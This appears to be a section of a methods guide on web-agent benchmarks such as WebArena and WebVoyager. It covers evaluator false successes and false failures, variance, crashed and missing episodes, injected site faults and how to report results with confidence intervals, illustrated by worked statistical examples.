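Averaged over several benchmarks, the three runs had a standard deviation of about 1 point. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports a similar figure for agents that build machine-learning models. Runs with three training seeds scored 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, and the team did not use test scores to choose the seeds or the saved versions. All three runs started from the same partly trained model, so the spread covers only the last stage of training.

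With a standard deviation of 1 point, a comparison of two single runs would almost never show a true gain of 7.7 points as a loss. It would show a true gain of 2 points as a loss about 8% of the time, and a gain of 1 point about 24% of the time.

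## Errors that more runs do not remove

More tasks, runs and training seeds reduce chance error, which raises some scores and lowers others, but not systematic error, which moves every score in the same direction. For example, an evaluator that rejects a correct answer because of its format will reject the same answer again in the next run.

Suppose an agent really completes 40% of WebArena's 812 tasks, and the evaluator accepts 54% of its successes and 9% of its failures. The expected score is

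$$0.40 \times 0.54 + 0.60 \times 0.09 = 0.27$$

One run has a standard error of 1.6 points and a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 30%, which excludes the true rate. Ten runs would narrow the interval to 26% to 28%, or narrower, but it would still be centered on the wrong rate. With a systematic error of $b$, the typical total error is $\sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + b^2}$. Here $b$ is 13 points, so the nine extra runs reduce the total error only from 13.1 to 13.0 points.

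### False failures and false successes

The 54% and 9% are realistic. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 recorded attempts by four models on five benchmarks, including WebArena and WorkArena. Six web-agent researchers judged whether each attempt succeeded. The benchmarks' own scoring programs accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful, and 83.8% of the attempts they accepted were real successes. For WebArena, the published percentages imply these counts:

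| | Success, according to experts | Failure, according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Program accepts | 64 | 17 |
| Program rejects | 55 | 174 |

Many false failures come from strict text matching. In one WebArena task, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that gives Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails because the scoring program accepts only the name.

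These rates may not hold for all 812 tasks, since Lù and colleagues sampled across websites and scoring methods instead of taking a simple random sample. The experts can also be wrong. A second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of GPT-4o's WebArena attempts. At WorkArena level 2, the program accepted only about 20 of the 52 attempts that the experts considered successful. The experts may have misjudged some of the others, because the program can check database records that a screenshot doesn't show.

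Two reviews from 2026 also found false failures on WebArena or its smaller version:

| Review | Rejected attempts that people or model judges checked | Share that were really successes |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentRewardBench* | 229 by four models, WebArena | 24% |
| *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) | A small WebArena sample | 21.7% |
| *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* | 468 by GPT 5.5 in four conditions | 10% |

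The 21.7% is consistent with 5 errors in 23 attempts. That would give an interval from 10% to 42%, so the figure doesn't conflict with either of the other results. Across five benchmarks, the same review found that 15.3% of failure verdicts were wrong, including some on tasks that no longer worked. Its two model judges found 14 and 10 false failures with screenshots, but only 8 and 6 without them.

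In the WebArena-Lite audit, human review raised GPT 5.5's success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 points, depending on the condition. Reviewers accepted equivalent answer formats and harmless extra text, but not partly completed forms or answers without evidence. They checked only runs that the scoring program had rejected, so their corrections could only raise the score. In the best condition, the program accepted 51 runs and the reviewers added 12, for a total of 63. If 21% of the program's 51 were false successes, as in *AgentRewardBench*, removing those 11 runs would lower the total to 52.

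WebArena sometimes counts wrong answers as successes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a question about how long a journey on foot and then by car would take. The correct answer was 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, and the language model grading the answer marked it correct.

Using language models as judges throughout would replace one bias with another. None of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the attempts they accepted were failures. The judges tended to accept the agent's account of what it had done. One judge recorded a purchase when the agent had only put a box of cereal in the shopping cart. A majority vote, as in *Surfer 2*, can't correct a mistake that all the judges make.

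The best way to measure evaluator error is to have people review random samples of both accepted and rejected runs. Suppose an agent scores 40%, and reviewers find 5 false successes among 100 accepted runs and 10 false failures among 100 rejected ones. The corrected success rate is

$$0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.10 = 0.44$$

In addition to the chance error from the tasks and the agent, the review has a standard error of about 2 points, which shrinks as people check more runs.

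### When evaluator errors cancel

If an evaluator accepts a share $r$ of successes and a share $f$ of failures, and both shares are the same for two agents, the measured gap is

$$q_A - q_B = (r-f)(p_A-p_B)$$

where $p$ is the true success rate and $q$ the measured one. The better agent still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks. With the WebArena rates, a true lead of 10 points becomes 4.5 points, and detecting it takes roughly five times as many tasks. Broken tasks that nobody can pass have a milder effect: if they make up 10% of the benchmark, every gap shrinks by 10%.

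The ranking can be wrong if the evaluator's error rates differ between agents. On WebArena, the experts ranked GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL, while the program ranked it below:

| Agent | Successes according to experts | Successes according to the program | Expected from the program with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 of 78 | 24 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 33 of 78 | 20 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26 of 78 | 23 | 19 |
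| Llama 3.3 | 17 of 76 | 14 | 14 |

This reversal alone is weak evidence of unequal error rates, because it is only 1.3 standard errors from the result expected with equal rates. But the program for WorkArena level 2 also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, contrary to the experts, and the program for VisualWebArena gave the two agents equal scores, although the experts put GPT-4o 14 points ahead. Together, the three results are 3.2 standard errors from what equal rates would produce, which is still significant after correction for the six possible pairs of agents. The scoring programs therefore probably rejected a larger share of GPT-4o's successes than of Qwen's. GPT-4o's answers may have contained extra words more often, but the published figures are not enough to test this.

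Even with a single model, evaluator errors can be as large as the difference under study. In the WebArena-Lite audit, review changed the comparisons as follows:

| Change to the GPT 5.5 agent | Automatic score | After human review |
|---|---|---|
| Guide text added, 15 steps | No change | 3 more tasks |
| Guide text added, 25 steps | 8 more tasks | 6 more tasks |
| Limit raised from 15 to 25 steps, no guide text | 6 fewer tasks | 1 fewer task |
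| Limit raised from 15 to 25 steps, with guide text | 2 more tasks | 2 more tasks |

In the automatic scores, the agent without guide text appears to lose six tasks when the limit is longer, but review removes five of those losses. Review recovered between 9 and 14 successes per condition, and chance could explain that spread.

### What WebArena Verified repaired

The revised benchmark replaces much of the text matching with comparisons based on data type, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. Agents return a structured answer with the kind of task they performed, whether it succeeded and what they found. The evaluator also checks a record of the traffic between the browser and the website, and it no longer uses a language model as a judge.

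Some of these changes make scoring stricter. According to the *WebArena Verified* documentation, an agent asked to report data could pass the original test just by opening the right page. Such an agent now fails because it describes its work as navigation instead of retrieval.

*WebArena Verified* reports an 11% reduction in false failures, but this figure doesn't show how much the baseline agent's score changed. If that agent had 100 false failures, removing 11% of them would raise its score on 812 tasks by 1.4 points. If the 11% is instead a share of all tasks, its score would rise by about 11 points, minus any false successes that the new rules removed.

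Scoring the same recorded runs with both evaluators would isolate the effect of the repairs, because the agent's behaviour would be identical. The new evaluator can score stored runs without the websites, but old WebArena recordings would lack the structured answers it requires.

The revised benchmark also differs between versions. Its "Hard" subset has 137 tasks in the paper's abstract but 258 in the documentation, so two scores on this subset may come from different sets of tasks.

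Errors in the original tasks matter more as agents improve. *WebChoreArena* reviewed 229 WebArena tasks and found annotation errors in 75 and scoring problems in another 59. It estimated that these faults would cap scores at around 80%. The 134 faulty tasks are 16.5% of all 812 tasks, so the ceiling would be nearer 83% if none of them were passable. The best agent on Steel's leaderboard, at 73.2%, is already close to both figures.

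### GPT-4o's rise from 23.5% to 31.4%

Drouin and colleagues measured GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena at 23.5% in 2024, and the BrowserGym team measured it at 31.4% later that year. The gap is 3.6 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The BrowserGym team suggested that the model was a newer version or had been exposed to the benchmarks during training, the same two explanations they gave for GPT-4o's gain at WorkArena level 2. They described the two agents as very similar but attributed the 23.5% to the WorkArena++ paper, which had only reprinted it. The original agent differed from theirs in at least two ways. It was limited to 15 steps, while BrowserGym suggested 30, and its prompt didn't include its reasoning from earlier steps. The software had also changed. Neither paper tested how much any of these differences contributed.

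The longer limit probably explains little of the rise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged only 6.8 steps per WebArena task in the BrowserGym tests, and raising the limit from 15 to 25 steps barely changed GPT 5.5's corrected scores in the WebArena-Lite audit. The added reasoning history could have had a larger effect.

GPT-4o's results on other benchmarks only partly support a general improvement in the model. Its score rose at WorkArena level 2, but the changes at level 1 (up 2.8 points) and on MiniWoB (down 2.3 points) are not significant.

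Running the older GPT-4o with the newer agent would have separated the causes. The difference between that score and 23.5% would measure the effect of changing the agent and software, and the difference from 31.4% would measure the effect of changing the model. This experiment is possible only while the provider offers the old version. Comparing two models in the same study avoids this problem if both use the same agent, software and limits, although a prompt can still suit one model better. *Surfer 2*, for example, added starting prompts for each category of WebArena task, so its score partly reflects those prompts.

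### Changes that earlier tasks leave behind

Resetting WebArena's websites between agents removes one agent's changes before the next agent starts, but changes that an agent makes during a run, such as an edited profile or a new post, are still there for its later tasks.

These leftover changes can cause successes as well as failures. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of how web agents should represent pages, found six successes that occurred only because changes had accumulated on the sites. Removing the six reversed one of its conclusions. The study found no such case in 37 WebArena episodes, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%, and the check could have missed some cases. The WebArena-Lite audit found at least one task that an earlier run may have affected.

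Boisvert and colleagues reduced this problem in WorkArena++ by creating a new user account for each task and deleting it afterwards. On WebArena, researchers can rerun suspicious tasks on freshly reset sites and compare the results. If two agents start from the same reset, these errors won't necessarily cancel, because the agents will make different changes as they work.

### Operator at 87% and 68.6%

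Live websites add errors that self-hosted copies avoid. OpenAI reported that Operator, its web agent, had a success rate of 87% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) measured Operator at 68.6% on a revised version with 535 tasks, *Emergence WebVoyager*. Their score has a standard error of 2.0 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

The two scores measure different things, though. Akkil and colleagues judged about 15% of the original tasks too easy, because a model could answer them from memory or with a simple search. They removed such tasks and added harder ones. If they replaced 15% of the tasks and kept the rest, this could lower a score by at most 15 points, and only if Operator had solved every removed task and failed every new one. They also required agents to finish on a named website, whereas the original benchmark let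 them try other sites or a search engine. Operator and the websites may also have changed between the tests. OpenAI excluded an unknown number of tasks and did not describe its scoring method.

Akkil and colleagues' comparison of earlier WebVoyager evaluations shows how much such choices vary. The developers of Browser Use, an open-source web agent, removed 55 tasks as impossible and reported a success rate of 89% on the other 588. If the agent had failed all 55, its score on the full benchmark would have been about 81%. They also reviewed only the runs their automatic evaluator marked as failed or unknown, so false successes stayed in the results. The developers of Skyvern, another agent, changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars.

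Results also depend on when and where evaluators run the tasks. More than 75 of the original tasks contain fixed dates that have since passed. Evaluators move these dates into the future, but a later date can require more clicks through a calendar. Some evaluators ran the tasks from India and others from the United States, and sites may show different pages in the two countries. Some also counted a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors, as a failure, while others didn't say how they handled it.

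Akkil and colleagues set dates relative to the day of the test, recommended a US IP address, and allowed retries only after external problems such as outages. Their two annotators agreed on 95.9% of judgments, which is good evidence of consistent scoring but doesn't show how much of the 18-point drop came from scoring. Running Operator on the original tasks under the new rules would separate the effects of the tasks and the rules.

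### Faults injected on purpose

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, measured what happens when websites malfunction. They placed a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agent and the site. The proxy can delay a page or replace it with an error message without changing the agent or the benchmark. They tested an agent called SteP with GPT-4o on 660 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map tasks because of setup problems:

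| Condition | Success rate | Success rate with advice to refresh the page | Average steps without the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without faults | 12.4% | Not tested | 12.6 |
| Network errors | 3.7% | 7.1% | 3.2 |
| Server errors | 5.3% | 9.0% | 3.0 |

The first row is a control. Kara and colleagues found that the proxy alone did not reduce success, so the drops come from the faults. When the agent hit network errors, it often declared the task impossible almost immediately, which explains the short runs.

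These experiments measure how much faults lower success rates, not how often faults occur in ordinary evaluations. Even infrequent faults can matter. Server errors removed 57% of SteP's successes. If an agent that normally scores 50% were equally sensitive and had such errors in a tenth of its episodes, its score would fall by about 3 points. More runs on the same unreliable server would not correct this.

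Faults don't cancel out of a comparison between agents when the agents recover from them differently. On WebVoyager, network errors lowered a different agent's success rate from 42% to 2%, but server errors lowered it only to 30%. That agent goes to Google when it sees an error page, which helped with a broken site but not with a broken connection. Advice to refresh the page brought its score back to 41% in both cases. On REAL, a set of 112 tasks on copies of popular sites, the same advice made no clear difference for network errors, with about five successes without it and four with it. Training can widen such differences. A later version of the study by Kara and colleagues reports that fine-tuning a small model on examples of recovery improved its recovery rate by a relative 88.9%.

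To estimate the effect of real faults, researchers can count the episodes that contain error pages and rerun them once the site works. They should rerun affected successes as well as failures, since rerunning only the failures gives the agent extra chances. When comparing two agents, alternating between them over the same days makes them equally likely to encounter a slow server or a changed page. On WebArena, alternating requires a separate copy of the sites for each agent.

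## Recording and writing up a result

A bare percentage is hard to check or compare with a later agent's score. If researchers also release the outcome of every episode, anyone can recalculate the standard error, group the results by template or run a paired test against a new agent. This takes little extra work because the benchmark software already saves most of the information.

### What to record

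The name of a benchmark doesn't identify its task list. *SynWeaver* (2026), which presents a method for generating training data for web agents, reports results on "WebArena". It left out tasks that involve several websites and used one randomly chosen task per template, for a total of 226 tasks. This design is reasonable because no two tasks share a template, but another team that repeats the random draw will get a different list, so the record needs to include the 226 task numbers.

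Researchers should write down the step limit, the time limit, the number of runs and the rule for crashed episodes before the first episode starts. Otherwise they may choose them after seeing which choices give a better score.

A record should include the model's dated version and its host as well as its name. A model can change under the same name through unannounced updates. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) also notes that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts, may supply differently compressed versions of one model. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues ran both of their Llama models through OpenRouter. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for maintaining computer systems, fixed the versions of both the model and the program around it, and excluded services that choose a model automatically.

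AgentLab saves the benchmark version, package versions, code version, operating system and time of each study. The date matters on WorkArena because ServiceNow sometimes makes small changes to the site that hosts it. Researchers also need to note any settings they changed. According to ServiceNow's *AgentLab* documentation, ignoring WebArena's required task order to run more tasks in parallel may lower performance by 1–2%, about one standard error for a full run.

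*DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark of 25 tasks for interactive agents, records the dates of its runs and, for most tasks, the task revision and prompt version. Six tasks had run with a later prompt than the rest. Because the records identified these tasks, the researchers could exclude them and confirm that the ranking by success rate stayed the same.

For the results themselves, the most useful format is a table with one row per attempt. These rows are invented:

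| Agent | Task | Template | Run | Attempt | How the episode ended | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 118 | 41 | 1 | 1 | Agent stopped | 1 |
| A | 118 | 41 | 2 | 1 | Site unreachable | None |
| A | 118 | 41 | 2 | 2 | Agent stopped | 0 |
| A | 119 | 41 | 1 | 1 | Step limit | 0 |

WorkArena results also need a column for the task seed. The attempt column keeps readers from mistaking a relaunch for an independent run, and the empty score distinguishes a crash from a failure. A column for the evaluator's version is useful too, because researchers can rescore saved episodes. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) compares three versions of a computer-use agent on WebArena Verified, and the scores for two of them come from rescoring existing episodes.

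Full logs can reveal problems that this table would miss. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of all 21,730 episodes in their study. When they searched the logs, they found that benchmark data had leaked into one of their customer-service agents, and they excluded its results.

### Crashed episodes

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues write that system failures are frequent in web-agent experiments. Servers stop responding, third-party software has bugs, and model providers limit the number of requests. Researchers can drop the crashed episodes, count them as failures or relaunch them.

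Suppose an agent would solve 50% of its tasks if nothing ever crashed, and 6% of episodes crash. The expected score depends on which episodes those are:

| Treatment | Crashes hit 6% of all episodes at random | Crashes hit 2% of would-be successes and 10% of would-be failures |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 50.0% | 52.1% |
| Count them as failures | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| Relaunch up to three times | 50.0% | 50.0% to 52.1% |

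If crashes are random, dropping crashed episodes and relaunching them are both harmless, although dropping leaves fewer results. But crashes are often not random, because failed episodes tend to be longer and so have more chances to crash. In the last column, 100 episodes produce on average 49 successes, 45 failures and six crashes. Dropping the crashes gives a success rate of 49/94, or 52.1%.

Relaunching helps more when the agent is consistent. If the agent always gets the same result on a given task, the relaunch recovers the missing result and the score is correct. If it has a 50% chance of success on every task, relaunching inflates the score as much as dropping does, because most of the relaunched episodes were about to fail.

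AgentLab relaunches failed experiments up to three times, and a researcher can relaunch the remaining errors by hand. This is reasonable when a provider's server was down, but relaunching biases the result when the agent caused the crash, for instance by writing a prompt too long for the model, because the crash is then part of the agent's performance. Some agent-caused errors do count as failures. For example, a task fails with AgentLab's standard agent if the model gives four answers in a row that the software can't interpret. Timeouts are harder to classify, since the same time limit can stop a frozen browser or a slow agent.

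The worst practice is to rerun ordinary failures and count any success as the result. Ye and colleagues ran a GPT-5-mini agent three times on WebArena. Rerunning each failed task up to twice would have raised its score from 54.8% to about 65%.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, designates one result per task for each model and never replaces a failure with a better rerun. It puts timeouts and cut-off answers in their own categories, separate from infrastructure faults. *DeliverBench* (2026), which tests agents on professional projects, disables automatic retries. If scoring or storage fails after the agent has handed in its work, the researchers keep that work rather than asking the agent to redo it.

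On WebArena, a relaunch can also start from a website that the crashed attempt changed. For example, the agent may have posted a comment just before the crash, and the evaluator could then credit the second attempt with the first one's work. Resetting the sites takes about five minutes, so it is practical to rerun the crashed tasks together after one reset.

Some episodes crash in every benchmark run. *NorthCUA Technical Report* keeps all 812 tasks in the denominator and counts timeouts and evaluation errors as failures, so the unmodified agent's 521 successes give a success rate of 64.2%. Gao and colleagues similarly score missing attempts as zero. This is a good default because it can't inflate a score. It can still distort a comparison if one agent crashes more often for reasons outside its control, so the number of crashes should appear beside each agent's score.

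### Missing tasks

When a team can't run a whole group of tasks, the missing tasks are rarely typical of the benchmark. *ENVS* (2026), a study of agents on the desktop benchmark OSWorld, excludes 68 of 368 tasks because their evaluators were unreliable or their websites were inaccessible. The excluded tasks include 30 of the 46 for the Chrome browser. This reduces Chrome's share of the test from 12.5% to 5.3%, so the score on the remaining 300 tasks gives much less information about web browsing.

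Without any assumption about the missing tasks, we can still calculate limits for the full score by counting them all as failures or all as successes. *Web$hell* gives scores for four agents on 789 of WebArena Verified's 812 tasks, while Kara and colleagues ran 660 of WebArena's 812 tasks in their WAREX study, without the map tasks. The published rates imply these counts:

| Agent | Successes | Reported score | Lowest over 812 | Highest over 812 |
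|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web$hell | 536 of 789 | 67.9% | 66.0% | 68.8% |
| Search, browser and file tools combined | 456 of 789 | 57.8% | 56.2% | 59.0% |
| CLI-Anything Browser | 454 of 789 | 57.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| Fetch-then-Explore | 208 of 789 | 26.4% | 25.6% | 28.4% |
| SteP, without injected faults (WAREX) | 82 of 660 | 12.4% | 10.1% | 28.8% |

The first agent solved 80 more tasks than the runner-up, so the 23 missing tasks are too few to change first place. Even if the first agent had failed all 23 and the runner-up had solved them all, the first agent would still lead by 57 tasks, or 7.0 points, which is 2.9 standard errors if the two agents' results are treated as separate samples. Second and third place are two tasks apart, so the missing tasks could easily reverse them.

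These limits don't include chance error. A range that includes it runs from the lower end of the confidence interval around the lowest score to the upper end of the interval around the highest. For the leading agent, this range is about 63% to 72%.

For SteP, the limits are almost 19 points apart because 152 tasks are missing. The extremes are implausible, since an agent that solves 12% of the other tasks won't solve every map task. If its success rate on the missing tasks were between half and twice its rate on the rest, its full score would be between 11.3% and 14.7%. That range depends on a guess about map tasks, so the 12.4% is better described as a score on 660 tasks. Comparisons between runs with and without faults are still fair, because Kara and colleagues left out the same tasks each time.

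Two of their other WebArena scores, 3.7% and 9.0%, don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 660 tasks. They could be 25 and 60 successes with the percentages rounded down, or a few episodes could be missing. Reporting the counts alongside the percentages would have shown which explanation was right.

One paper can also use two denominators for the same benchmark. *Web$hell* reports 67.9% on WebArena Verified in its main results and 74.0% for a combined search and browser agent. The 74.0% looks better, but it comes from a random sample of 100 tasks and has a standard error of 4.4 points.

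Missing results can make a score on a small task set almost useless. *Task-State Governance* (2026) tests a system that helps agents check and recover their work. In one experiment, it has valid results for 23 of 36 tasks and correctly lists the other 13 as missing. The success rate on all 36 tasks would be 36 percentage points higher if every missing task had succeeded than if every one had failed.

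### What the checklist, journal, leaderboard and software enforce

The paper checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, includes a question about whether a paper reports suitable and correctly defined error bars or other information about statistical significance. Under its guidelines, authors should state which sources of variation an error bar covers, how they calculated it, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values.

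Authors can answer "No" and give a reason. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, did so for their benchmark of customer-service agents because additional seeds would have cost too much. Cost is a good reason for not measuring variation between runs, but an error bar for the choice of tasks needs no extra runs. At a success rate of 50%, the binomial standard error is 7.1 points for their 50 airline tasks and 4.7 points for each of their two sets of 114. Error bars of this size would not change their main finding, because Gemini 3 Flash scored 82–94% on the older tasks and 28–61% on theirs.

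Keren and colleagues add that they report pass^3 for the airline tasks, which reflects variation between attempts. That score needs an error bar too. A "Yes" on the checklist wouldn't show that a paper had dealt with paired comparisons, related tasks or missing episodes, because the question doesn't cover them.

AgentLab's reproducibility journal is a shared file of past results. One command adds an experiment's score, along with the agent's name, the benchmark and the software versions. The journal contains only the results that researchers choose to add, and a summary score isn't enough for a paired test. AgentLab can also replay an old episode's actions on the same task seed and show how the agent's prompts differ. This helps detect changes in a website or the software, but not in the model, because the actions come from the old recording.

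The BrowserGym leaderboard has a column for reproduced scores, and Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues encourage users to add to it. A result can appear without any replication, so a blank in that column doesn't count against the result.

The evalci library makes the calculations easier. Chandrahas designed it for a table with one row per result, containing the task, model, score and, for repeated runs, the run number. AgentLab can export a study's episodes as a table, so a researcher mostly needs to rename columns. One command then produces a line with the difference between two models, its 95% confidence interval, the p-value and the number of tasks. Clustered intervals require a separate function, which the user must remember to apply. The library can't recover deleted episodes or, as Chandrahas notes, correct for scores that come from different evaluation procedures.

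### A misleading result line and a sound one

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two agents each ran three times on WebArena. The new agent solved 493, 499 and 511 of the 812 tasks, and the baseline solved 476, 482 and 485. A misleading report of these results would be:

> Our agent achieves 62.9 ± 1.1% on WebArena, outperforming the baseline (58.6%) by 4.3 points.

This compares the new agent's best run with the baseline's worst. The 1.1 is the standard deviation of the new agent's three scores, so it leaves out both the baseline's variation and the choice of tasks. A sound report would average all the runs and compare the agents task by task:

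> On all 812 WebArena tasks (241 templates), with three runs per agent, our agent averaged 61.7% and the baseline 59.2%, a paired difference of 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for these 812 tasks is 0.9 to 4.0 points, based on variation between runs. For new templates, it is −0.9 to 5.8 points, based on a standard error clustered by template. Our agent is probably better on this task list, but we can't tell whether it is better on other web tasks. Eleven of the 4,872 episodes crashed again after a relaunch, and we counted them as failures.
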